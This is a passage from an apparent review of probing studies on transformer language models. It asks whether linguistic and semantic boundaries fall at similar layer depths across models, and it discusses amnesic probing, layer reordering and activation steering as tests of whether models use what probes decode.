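The size of the effect depended on the task. Fine-tuning on sentiment, on whether a sentence answers a question, and on MNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, removed much of the information from the upper layers, while fine-tuning on paraphrases, sentence similarity and RTE removed little. Durrani and colleagues suggest that some tasks rely more on linguistic knowledge. But RTE and MNLI both test whether one text follows from another, so the kind of task can't be the whole explanation. MNLI has about 390,000 training examples and RTE about 2,500. The training sets for sentiment and question answering are also much larger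 than those for paraphrases and sentence similarity. The amount of further training may therefore determine where the apparent boundary falls.

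## Whether different models have boundaries at the same depth

A boundary whose position is uncertain in one model could still be real if many models have it at the same depth, because noise in one model's scores should not recur in another's. The strength of this evidence depends on exactly what matches across the models and how similar the models were to begin with.

### Three kinds of agreement

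Suppose a researcher probes four invented models on three tasks, and each probe curve has one clear jump. The table shows the layer where each jump occurs.

| Model | Number of layers | Parts of speech | Semantic roles | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 24 | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| C | 24 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| D | 32 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

All four models have a boundary, but only models A and B have all their boundaries at the same relative depths, with scores jumping at 0.17, 0.42 and 0.75. Model C has the same order of tasks as A and B, but its topic score jumps at 0.50. In model D, all three scores jump at layer 16, probably because of a general change in how easily a probe can read the vectors.

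Models can also agree on order or position without having any boundaries, since smooth curves have peaks and steepest steps too.

Some kinds of agreement between models are more likely to occur by chance than others. Three tasks will fall in the same order in two models by chance one time in six, but eight tasks will do so only one time in 40,320. Two boundaries placed at random lie within 0.1 of each other in relative depth 19% of the time, so a study that counts such near misses as matches will find many by chance.

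Testing whether boundaries fall at the same relative depth requires models with different numbers of layers. If probe accuracy jumps at layer 9 in two 12-layer models, the jump may occur at layer 9 in any model, or three quarters of the way through any model. A 24-layer model can distinguish these possibilities, because the jump would occur at layer 9 in the first case and at layer 18 in the second.

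### Why four models are not four confirmations

Zhang and Dong's claim that transformers have three stages rests on four models. Agreement among four models can come from things they share:

- **Training text.** Many models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles.
- **Objective.** All decoders learn to predict the next token, so they all have to turn their last hidden states into a prediction.
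- **Length.** BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 Small each have 12 layers.
- **Probing data.** If the words alone give away the answers in a test set, the probe curve will start high in every model.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter:

effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is higher the more the shared factors shift the measured boundaries in the same direction. If ρ is 0.5, four models count as 1.6 independent ones and 24 models count as 1.9. Adding more models never brings the total above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. The true ρ for probing boundaries is unknown, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

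Li and Subramani probed 25 models, 19 of them on English. Six of those 19 are further-trained copies of another model on the list, and most of the six were trained to follow instructions. Several others are different sizes of one model. The 19 models belong to nine families, and different families also share training text.

The list also includes six Goldfish models, which make it possible to separate these factors because they have the same design and size but each learned from a different language. Li and Subramani's main results average each language's scores over several models, so they don't show the Goldfish results separately. The averages still show that the language matters. Probe accuracy for a word's dictionary form falls from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish, but stays between 0.6 and 0.8 in the later layers in Russian and Chinese. A researcher who put a boundary where accuracy drops below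 0.5 would find one in Turkish and none in Russian.

### Three encoders with different objectives

Fayyaz and colleagues compared three 12-layer models with different training objectives. BERT is trained to fill in masked words, XLNet to predict the words of a text in varying orders, and ELECTRA to spot which words in a text another model has replaced. XLNet also differs from BERT in its attention, so the objective isn't the only difference between those two models.

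Their probes covered five of the edge-probing tasks: dependencies, entity types, semantic roles, coreference and relations. They measured description length with the online code of Voita and Titov and reported it as compression, the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. A compression of 1 means the probe learned nothing useful.

In BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, compression starts low, is higher in the middle layers and declines towards the last layer. But the average layer, weighted by compression, is earlier in XLNet than in BERT and later in ELECTRA. ELECTRA's best layer still has the highest compression on every task, for example 5.88 on coreference, compared with 4.58 for BERT and 3.97 for XLNet, so its later average doesn't mean that it encodes these properties less well.

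Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training objective causes the difference. BERT and XLNet have to recover the words of the text at the top of the network, a fairly superficial task, so their last layers may discard some linguistic information. ELECTRA has to judge whether each word fits its context, which probably requires that information up to the end. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only one model per objective, so other causes remain possible.

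The result counts against a shared relative depth, since models with the same number of layers differ. The size of the difference is harder to judge because weighting layers by compression pulls the average towards layer 6, much as weighting them by accuracy does.

Fayyaz and colleagues used compression because mixing weights had given a misleading result for XLNet. An earlier study had trained a probe on a weighted mixture of XLNet's layers, found a large weight on layer 0, and concluded that XLNet relies heavily on its word embeddings for coreference. The large weight was misleading because XLNet's layer-0 vectors are far shorter than those of its other layers.

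If a probe needs equal contributions from layer 0, with vectors of length 1, and layer 12, with vectors of length 10, its mixing weights must be 10/11 for layer 0 and 1/11 for layer 12, which puts the centre of gravity at layer 1.1. If both layers had vectors of the same length, it would be at layer 6. BERT's vectors have about the same length at every layer, so its mixing weights are less distorted, but comparing them with XLNet's could show a difference that comes only from vector length. Rescaling the vectors before mixing reduces the problem.

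### Word meaning in decoders and encoders

The depth at which word meaning is easiest to find also seems to depend on the kind of model. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2 on Word-in-Context, a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Cosine similarity between the word's vectors reflected meaning best around layers 6 to 8 of 32, a relative depth of about 0.2. In encoders, the later layers are typically more informative.

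The difference may come from the training objective. A decoder has to predict the next word from the current word's final hidden state, so the current word's meaning matters less there. In an encoder like BERT, a word's final hidden state mainly has to represent that word. If this is right, testing more decoders would not show whether encoders have the same boundary.

Studies of decoders also disagree. Marques and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Scott and colleagues of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In all three, the vectors for two senses of an ambiguous word are furthest apart in the middle layers and move closer together again by the last layers. Rizwan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Gemma 3 12B, where scores on word senses fall in the middle layers and partly recover later. Scott and colleagues compared the vectors directly, while Rizwan and colleagues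 trained probes, so the results can't show whether the models differ or only the measurements do.

### Two small models that peak at opposite ends

The most extreme disagreement is in Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026), where probe accuracy follows opposite trends across the layers of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The probes had to distinguish idioms such as "bite the bullet" from ordinary sentences such as "the dog is outside". Accuracy peaked at 0.975 in Llama, in layers 12 to 16 (the last quarter of the network), and at 0.85 in Gemma, in layer 0.

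The study used only 40 sentences, so accuracies of 0.975 and 0.85 correspond to 39 and 34 correct answers, and the 95% range around 0.85 is roughly 0.74 to 0.96. The peak at layer 0 can't reflect idiomatic meaning, because an average of word embeddings contains no information about how the words combine. The probe must have used differences in vocabulary between the two sets of sentences.

The decline in Gemma may also come from the method. At each layer, Bollepally and colleagues gave the probe only 15 of the numbers in each vector (Gemma's vectors have 1,152). They chose the numbers that varied most between sentences, which may not be the ones that distinguish idioms. A second measurement, the distance between the average idiom and the average ordinary sentence, grows towards the top in both models. It is largest at the last layer in Llama and at layer 25 in Gemma, just before a sharp drop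 at Gemma's final output. The probe results peak at opposite ends of the two models, but the distance peaks near the top in both.

### The best depth in nine recent decoders

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, provide better evidence that positions are similar across models. They probed nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. Averaged over the tasks, probes did best at around 70% depth in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the Llama and Gemma models.

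These positions are points inside the layer, not the hidden state it outputs. In eight of the nine models, the best place to probe was the second normalisation step, which rescales a token's vector after attention has updated it and before the MLP uses it. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, at four places. "Best place" means the best of all the combinations of layer and step that Odonnat and colleagues tested.

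| Model | Last hidden state | Hidden state at 60% depth | Normalisation step at 60% depth | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
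| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Probing every model at 60% depth lowers its score by at most 0.7 points compared with probing it at its best depth. So the curves must be quite flat around their peaks, and moving from 50% to 70% depth changes the score by less than a point. Odonnat and colleagues chose the best depths using the test scores, so part of the drop at 60% may be luck.

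At 60% depth, reading from the normalisation step instead of the hidden state in the same layer raises accuracy by 1.0 to 3.1 points. Using the hidden state at 60% depth instead of the last hidden state raises it by less, at most about 1.4 points. A researcher who compares two models layer by layer should therefore read both at the same point inside the layer.

The shared range of 50 to 70% helps in choosing a good layer for classification, but it shows where scores peak rather than where boundaries lie. The scores are also averaged over 24 tasks, and averaging tasks that peak at quite different depths could produce a broad peak between them.

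### What "middle" and "upper" mean

Summaries across studies often describe layer positions in words, which can make the positions look more alike than they are. *The Grammar of Transformers* classifies 56 probing studies by where syntactic information is easiest to decode, and the middle layers are the most common location. The review notes that the distinction between "middle" and "upper" layers is "somewhat subjective" and varies from study to study.

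Odonnat and colleagues describe the best layers in all nine of their models as intermediate, including those at about 70% depth in Qwen3. Jiang and colleagues define late layers as the last third, which starts at about 67%, so they would call the same Qwen3 layers late. Any researchers who call everything except the first and last few layers "middle" will report the middle for most models and tasks.

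The 56 studies are not independent results either. About 30% of the results in the review's whole database concern BERT, and 58% concern BERT and its variants. Only 13% of the studies compare encoders with decoders. The review also covers syntax, so even precise agreement on the middle layers would not show where semantic information is.

### Whether tasks come in the same order

The best-known order is the one Tenney and colleagues found in both BERT-base and BERT-large, which runs through five tasks from parts of speech to coreference. Two models would have the same order by chance only one time in 120. But BERT-base and BERT-large share their training text and objective, so the match shows little more than that the order holds when the number of layers changes.

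The order is less stable in RoBERTa, even though it is a close relative of BERT. Teo and Nguyen found the best layer in RoBERTa-base for each of the ten SentEval tasks, and these layers have a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those that Jawahar and colleagues found in BERT-base. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, but most of the tasks share the last layer as their best layer in RoBERTa.

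In Li and Subramani's larger set of models, word identity fades with depth in every English model family, but at different rates. Linear probes lose the most accuracy in encoders and less in small decoders, while large decoders keep more of it in their upper layers. The models therefore have no common layer where word identity ends. Inflection doesn't fade, so it has no place in the order.

Li and Subramani also found an abrupt change in only some model families. They counted how many directions they needed to account for most of the variation among a layer's vectors. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, this count collapses in the middle layers and rises again at the end, while in BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma, Llama and OLMo 2 it declines gradually. The collapse coincides with a few extremely large values in the vectors. The largest reaches about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

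A researcher looking for boundaries in the geometry of the vectors might therefore find two in Qwen2.5 and none in Llama, while inflection probes would show no boundary in either. The difference in geometry could partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found boundaries at similar positions across the Llama models and at scattered positions across the Qwen models, although they used a different geometric measure and did find boundaries in Llama.

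### Comparing layers without labels

Probes for a chosen task can miss what two models have in common. Other methods compare the layers of different models directly, without labels. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, did this for 24 decoders with 1 to 70 billion parameters from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and TII:

1. Run 2,048 texts from the web through each model and save the last token's hidden state at every layer.
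2. At each layer, find the ten texts whose vectors are most similar to a given text's vector.
3. For a layer of one model and a layer of another, count how many of the ten neighbours are the same, and average the share over all the texts.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers, which gives a grid of similarity scores for each pair of models.

For one article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.05 on average. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six, but Llama's layers 10 and 30 shared none. The two companies' models therefore grouped the texts similarly, and the grouping changed with depth in both.

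Two models can group texts similarly for reasons other than meaning. Many of the neighbours at the lower layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, and Wolfram and Schein suggest that this ending may dominate the vectors there. The last token's vector is especially likely to reflect it. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* reports that, in two decoders for code, the cosine similarity between programs and English descriptions closely followed the length of the programs, with rank correlations of up to 0.88 and 0.96. Two models could therefore have the same neighbours partly because both group texts by length. But length alone can't explain why the neighbours change between layers, since the texts stay the same.

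Wolfram and Schein compared all 276 pairs of models and found that similarity was highest along a diagonal, with early layers matching early layers and late layers matching late layers. A simple test that treats every pair of layers as independent gave p-values of at most 0.0000008. Because neighbouring layers resemble each other, they also used a bootstrap that resamples blocks of five by five layers, which gave p-values of at most 0.005. Each model appears in 23 pairs, so the 276 results are far from independent.

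The test is also loose when two models have different numbers of layers. Wolfram and Schein count a pair of layers as on the diagonal if the longer model's layer number exceeds the shorter one's by zero up to the difference in their number of layers. For Llama-3.1-70B with 80 layers and Mistral-7B with 32, this includes 61% of all pairs. Layer 1 of Mistral, for example, counts as matching any Llama layer from 1 to 49. A significant result therefore shows that the layers correspond roughly in order, but not that a given layer matches one at the same relative depth.

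Wolfram and Schein's more detailed results show that the most similar layers in two models are never far from the same relative depth, but also that the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond one to one, whatever the model's length. Layer 15 is at 47% of the depth of Mistral-7B but only 19% of Llama-3.1-70B. The longer model's extra layers seem to be in the middle, so relative depth is a poor way to align the early layers. Even in the ice-climbing example, layer 10 of Llama is at 31% of the depth, while layer 20 of the 42-layer Gemma is at 48%.

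### What sharp stages would look like

The shape of the similarity grid is also evidence about whether models have boundaries. If two models had the same three distinct stages, every layer in one model's middle stage would resemble every layer in the other's, and the grid would contain three rectangular blocks. If the layers changed gradually, the grid would instead show a band along the diagonal, with similarity fading on both sides. Wolfram and Schein mostly describe a diagonal band, but the later layers are all fairly similar to one another, which could indicate a shared final stage.

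How closely two models match at a given depth also depends on the input text. When one model was given books in English and another the same books in German, the diagonal was faint, and the middle layers were the most similar. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned copy and found that the two matched closely at all depths on web text, as expected of models that aren't independent. On prompts that contained instructions, their later layers differed much more.

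All 24 models are decoders, and results from other kinds of models suggest that boundary depth depends on the type of model. In Jiang and colleagues' 31 models, the main directions of the hidden states turned most sharply at an average relative depth of 0.56 in encoders trained to produce text embeddings, 0.89 in decoders trained for the same purpose, and 0.78 in ordinary decoders. A measurement artefact common to all models would not easily explain this difference between encoders and decoders.

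In the same models, the share of a text's nearest neighbours that stayed the same from one layer to the next was about equal in the first and last thirds of the encoders. In the decoders, it was higher in the last third than in the first, by 0.14 in the embedding models and 0.12 in the others. This fits Wolfram and Schein's finding that the later layers of decoders resemble one another. Marques and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Skean and colleagues that also points to training. It compared decoders, encoders and state-space models, which replace attention with a running memory, and found that the training objective determined whether the most useful representations were concentrated in the middle of the network or spread more evenly.

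Layers at similar depths can differ in linguistic content. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) divides each network into eighths and measures how strongly linguistic features, such as the type of relative clause, shape the vectors in each part. In one comparison, a layer of Pythia-1.4B had a similar profile to a layer of Mamba2-780M, a state-space model. In a layer of Qwen3-4B from the same eighth, the verb in a sentence mattered much more, even though Qwen3-4B, like Pythia, is a transformer. The comparison deliberately uses the closest and most distant layers, so it doesn't show how much layers at the same depth usually differ.

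### Which kind of agreement the evidence supports

The evidence best supports the claim that decoders' layers go through a loosely similar sequence of states, with word identity becoming harder to decode along the way. This is weaker than the claim that models share an order of linguistic tasks, to which RoBERTa is already an exception.

Scores peak at similar depths mainly in models from the same family. The three Qwen3 models all peak at about 70% depth, but the other families peak earlier, and encoders with the same number of layers peak at different depths depending on their training objective. The claim that every model has a boundary is the least tested, because these comparisons report peaks, averages and similarities instead of fitting a step to each model's scores.

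Similarity grids could allow a better test, because they match layers without assuming that relative depth is the right scale. Suppose topic scores jump at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and the grid pairs that layer with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. If the models share a boundary, Gemma's topic scores should also jump near layer 20 on texts that were not used to match the layers. A jump at a different layer would be evidence against a shared boundary.

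The best candidate for a shared boundary is the start of a decoder's last few layers. The later layers in Wolfram and Schein's study resemble one another, and Lombardo and colleagues found that the last phase has the same number of layers in Qwen2.5 models of different depths. But decoders probably use these layers to prepare the next token, so a boundary there would separate understanding the text from predicting its continuation, rather than one level of meaning from another.

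## Whether models use the semantic content that probes find

Even a perfect probe score does not show whether the model's later layers use the content that the probe decodes. To test this, researchers can erase one property from the hidden states, skip or reorder whole layers, or push the hidden states in a chosen direction, and then measure how the model's output changes. If a boundary separates two kinds of processing, these interventions should have different effects before and after it.

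### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased linguistic properties from BERT-base one at a time and checked how well it could still predict words. Their method has six steps:

1. Collect the hidden states of many words that have labels for the property, such as part of speech.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the label.
3. Subtract from every hidden state the part that lies along the directions the probe uses.
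4. Train a new probe on what remains and subtract its directions too. Stop when a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the cleaned hidden states to the rest of the model and measure how much its word predictions change.
6. Repeat step 5 with the same number of random directions removed, to see how much damage any removal does.

For a single direction w, the subtraction in step 3 is

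h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

In the toy encoder, the vector of "bank" in "Her savings bank closed" is (1.2, 0.8) at layer 2, and the probe's weights for finance are (0, 3). Since w·h is 2.4 and w·w is 9, the formula subtracts (0, 0.8) and leaves (1.2, 0). The other three sentences also end up at (1.2, 0), so the two senses are indistinguishable from this point on. Real hidden states encode a property in many directions, so the procedure repeats. Erasing 12 coarse parts of speech from BERT took 22 rounds and removed 264 of 768 directions.

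The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, in per cent. BERT could see the words it had to predict, and it predicted 94% of them correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy without random directions | Word accuracy without the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
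| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entity types | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of content that probes can decode but BERT does not use at this point. Probes find them about 25 points more accurately than guessing, yet BERT predicts words slightly better without them. For entity types, the probe beats guessing by only 7 points, but erasing them lowers word accuracy by 11 points, compared with about 1 point for erasing random directions.

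Elazar and colleagues report a rank correlation of 8.5 (apparently on a scale of 100) between probe accuracy and importance, with p = 0.871. They conclude that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the property. But the near-zero correlation depends partly on how one scores the probes. If one first subtracts the accuracy of guessing the most common label, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy becomes 0.77. Six properties are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation.

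The method can also show what a model uses a property for. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from BERT, its accuracy at predicting masked conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, while its accuracy on masked nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to replace "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". It seems to need part-of-speech information mainly to identify where a function word belongs.

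### Erasing a property at each layer

Elazar and colleagues then erased each property at one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. With the word visible, probes could decode part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, so probe accuracy gives little reason to single out any layer. But erasing part of speech did by far the most damage at layer 11, where word prediction accuracy fell 41 points more than when random directions were erased. Erasing entity types also did the most damage at layer 11, with a loss of 31 points.

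The most important layers were quite different when the word was masked. Part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could decode it accurately only towards the last layers. Entity types mattered most at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. In both settings, the layers where a property is easiest to decode poorly predict where erasing it matters.

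These results conflict with the pipeline of Tenney and colleagues, who also kept the word visible but placed part of speech early in BERT. However, the layer where erasure does the most harm isn't necessarily where BERT handles the property, because later layers can rebuild what the researcher removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech at one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points when they erased it in the upper layers. The harm may peak at layer 11 partly because only one layer remains to rebuild the information.

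When words were masked, later layers recovered less of the information after early erasures. After part of speech was erased at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33 to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% from guessing. This is consistent with BERT working out a masked word's part of speech early and using it in later layers.

### Incomplete removal and collateral damage

The main objection to amnesic probing is that erasure can remove too little or too much. It can remove too little because it removes only what a linear probe can find. In the same-sign version of the "bank" example, the first linear probe would score at chance, so the procedure would stop without removing anything. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of incomplete removal in BERT, where probes sometimes scored higher in layers after an erasure. They call the removed information an approximation of the property and note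 that a nonlinear removal method could replace theirs.

Erasing a property can also remove information about correlated properties, such as a word's position in the sentence when its grammatical role is erased. Removing random directions controls for the number of directions removed but not for this correlation. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the correct label back to the model as extra input and retrained its output step. Word-prediction accuracy recovered from 61.9 to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech and from 83.1 to 96.1% for entity types. For grammatical links it reached only 73.8%, which suggests that erasing 738 of 768 directions also destroyed other content.

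Recovered accuracy is only limited evidence that the erasure left other content intact. With masked words, giving BERT the correct part of speech after the erasure raised its accuracy to 66.5%, well above the 57.0% it had reached before the erasure. The label added information that BERT had never had, which can hide damage to other content.

Erasing a property may change nothing because the property survives in a nonlinear form, which could explain the phrase-boundary result. The large losses from erasing part of speech could instead come from removing something that overlaps with it. Of the six properties, only entity types have much to do with meaning, so the study supports a general warning about probes more than any claim about where BERT uses semantic content.

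### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

Other researchers intervene on whole layers, so they don't need to isolate a property. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) rearranged the layers of Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, changing a block in the middle and leaving the first and last few layers in place. Without retraining Llama, they tested it on science questions, common sense, pronouns, word prediction and maths problems. The table orders the changes from most to least harmful.

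| Change to the middle layers | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | Falls quickly to the level of guessing |
| Skip them | Gradual decline |
| Run them side by side on the same input and average the results | Gradual decline, except in maths |
| Run them in reverse order | Gradual decline |
| Run them in random order (average of 10 tries) | Shallow decline |
| Run them side by side, and feed the average back in, three times in all | Shallowest decline |

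The middle layers must do different things, since copies of one layer can't replace the others. But they seem to share a common format for their inputs and outputs, since each still contributes when it receives its input from the wrong layer. Changing the layer order hurt performance most on tasks that need step-by-step reasoning. In one maths problem, the version that ran these layers side by side set up the sums correctly but calculated 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Performance held up better on common-sense and pronoun questions, which Sun and colleagues call semantic.

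Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the most likely next token, except for some changes at the ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that the first layer was the only one whose deletion did serious harm.

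Lad and colleagues found that swapping two layers generally does less damage than deleting one. The additive rule explains why. If F₁ and F₂ are the updates of two neighbouring layers, the two orders give

normal: h + F₁(h) + F₂(h + F₁(h))

swapped: h + F₂(h) + F₁(h + F₂(h))

If the updates F₁ and F₂ from two neighbouring layers depend little on each other, applying the layers to a hidden state h in either order gives approximately h + F₁(h) + F₂(h). A model's tolerance for swaps therefore measures how little neighbouring layers depend on each other. Deleting the first layer, by contrast, removes F₁(h) entirely.

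### What reordering means for the stage view

These experiments support the idea that the first and last layers differ from the rest. *No Free Swap* (2026) finds the same in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. It measures how much swapping two layers changes the output, in KL divergence. The change is below 0.10 for most pairs among layers 3 to 12, counted from 0, and above 2.0 for every pair that includes the first or last layer. In Llama 2 13B, Sun and colleagues found that hidden states fall into groups by similarity: the first layer, the next three, a large middle group, and the last one or two.

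The results are harder to reconcile with a middle boundary between grammar and meaning. If the layers above such a boundary needed finished grammar from the layers below it, running the middle layers in reverse order should severely damage performance, but in Llama 2 7B performance declines gradually. A defender of stages can answer that performance still declines, and that the benchmarks may be too easy to reveal the full loss. Robustness also varies by model. According to the appendix of *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Pythia-6.9B tolerates a changed order less well than Llama 2 or Mistral. BERT's results are less informative because the standard evaluation includes further training, which lets the model adapt to its new order.

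Lad and colleagues do propose stages, but of a different kind from those of Zhang and Dong:

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detokenization | Join word pieces and nearby words | Attention to nearby tokens; great damage from deletion |
| 2. Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Rising probe accuracy |
| 3. Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint |
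| 4. Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens dominate the last layers |

Only the second stage is mainly about meaning, and the last two are about producing the next token. To support the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes on the word-sense task Word-in-Context. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of all five models plotted, but the scores were only about 0.52 to 0.63, and guessing gives 0.50. They also applied the model's output step to each layer and found that the predicted next token was still very uncertain in the middle layers. They concluded that the model had not yet used the semantic features for prediction. As in Aoyama and Schneider's study, however, the output step may understate what earlier layers hold. Neither measurement alters the model, so they can't show whether the word-sense features matter later.

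*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) tests the dependence between layers more directly by skipping one layer and measuring how much the updates of all later layers change. Skipping a layer in the first half changes later computation a lot, while skipping one in the second half changes it little, except for some special layers at the very top. This fits a shift from building up information to refining a prediction somewhere near the middle, but it doesn't show how abrupt the shift is.

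A few 2026 results suggest sharper boundaries between layers. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) repeated a block of four middle layers, starting around layer 10, without any additional training. This improved performance on simple reasoning tasks, whereas repeating a single layer many times had been the most harmful change in Sun and colleagues' study. A block of different layers can evidently work as a unit. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) repeated and skipped blocks in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy on exam questions in six subjects. Repeating or skipping blocks that spanned layer 6 ruined accuracy, and the similarity between hidden states also changes sharply at that layer. The similarity changes again at layer 25, where skipping layers became roughly harmless.

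This is the best evidence so far that a boundary in the hidden states matters to a model's behaviour. But it comes from one model, and the similarity measure uses no labels, so the evidence can't show that meaning begins at layer 6. That layer is at a relative depth of 0.17, so it could equally be where the model finishes joining word pieces.

### Steering at different depths

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states while it generates text, to push the output towards some content. If different layers handle different kinds of content, a given vector should work better at some layers than at others.

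In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models named animals in clusters, such as farm animals and then sea animals. Leckie and colleagues tried to make a model switch to a chosen category by adding a vector at a single layer. They built one kind of vector from the names of animals in the category and another from a single label for it, such as "water".

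In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the vector built from names worked best at layer 40, where the model switched to the chosen category 68% of the time. The vector built from a label worked best at layer 32, where the model switched 45% of the time. Across most of the models, vectors from names grew more effective up to the last layer tested, while vectors from labels were most effective in the middle layers or somewhat later.

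The abstract category matters most below the top layers and particular words matter most near the end, which conflicts with the version of the stage view in which the top layers handle the most general content. But a vector of animal names at layer 40 passes through only two more layers before the output, so it may raise the scores of those names almost directly. We would expect its effect to grow with depth even if all the model's layers did similar work. This explanation doesn't predict that the effect of the label vector rises and then falls, so that pattern is better evidence for a difference between depths.

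In a second experiment, Leckie and colleagues looked for a direction that signals a coming switch to any new category. A linear classifier could predict switches about equally well from most layers. The best score in Gemma-2-9B was 0.72, at layer 26, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the direction at that layer raised the share of switches from 0.29 to 0.70, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.07. Random directions of the same size did not match these effects. The strength of the effect depended heavily on the layer, so probe scores can be similar across layers even when interventions at those layers have very different effects.

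Li and Subramani also steered many models to change a word's inflection and found strong effects at most depths. On average, their vectors shifted the probe's predictions by 0.9 to 1.0 out of a maximum of 1. In the Qwen2.5 models, the shift dropped to between 0.6 and 0.7 at about 10% of depth. But they measured the change in the probe's predictions instead of the text that the model wrote, a limitation they acknowledge. Moving a hidden state along the direction that a probe reads will change the probe's predictions whether or not the model uses that direction.

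### Analogies that probes decode and prompts do not elicit

A probe can also decode content that the model fails to use when asked. McGovern and colleagues compared their probes on Augustine's sermons with the same models' answers to a direct question. Each prompt asked the model to score how closely each of 20 passages paralleled a given passage. The table shows the quality of the resulting rankings, from 0 to 1, for this task and for a second one, which was to match stories that illustrate the same proverb.

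| Task | Probes on Llama 3 1B | Same model, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel passages in sermons | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Stories with the same proverb | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The prompted Llama model ranked a true parallel above a false one 47% of the time, no better than guessing. McGovern and colleagues describe this as a gap between what a model knows and what it can do. But the distance between passages reveals most of the answers, and the probes had better access to it. They read hidden states from the whole sermon, which can encode a passage's position, while the prompts listed the passages in random order to hide it. The gap may therefore come from this difference in access. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus did well without the distance cue, so the text alone is enough for the task, but the experiment doesn't show whether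 the small Llama model's hidden states contain the information those two models used.

For the stories, the prompted 1B model again ranked pairs at chance level (49%). A score of 0.35 is therefore probably close to guessing, and the matching probe score suggests that the small model holds little decodable information about which proverb a story illustrates. The probe scores also barely vary across layers, from 0.33 to 0.35, so they show no boundary. A prompted task tests only one kind of use. A model might use a parallel to predict the next word of a sermon but be unable to rate the parallel when asked.

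### A test that joins probes and interventions

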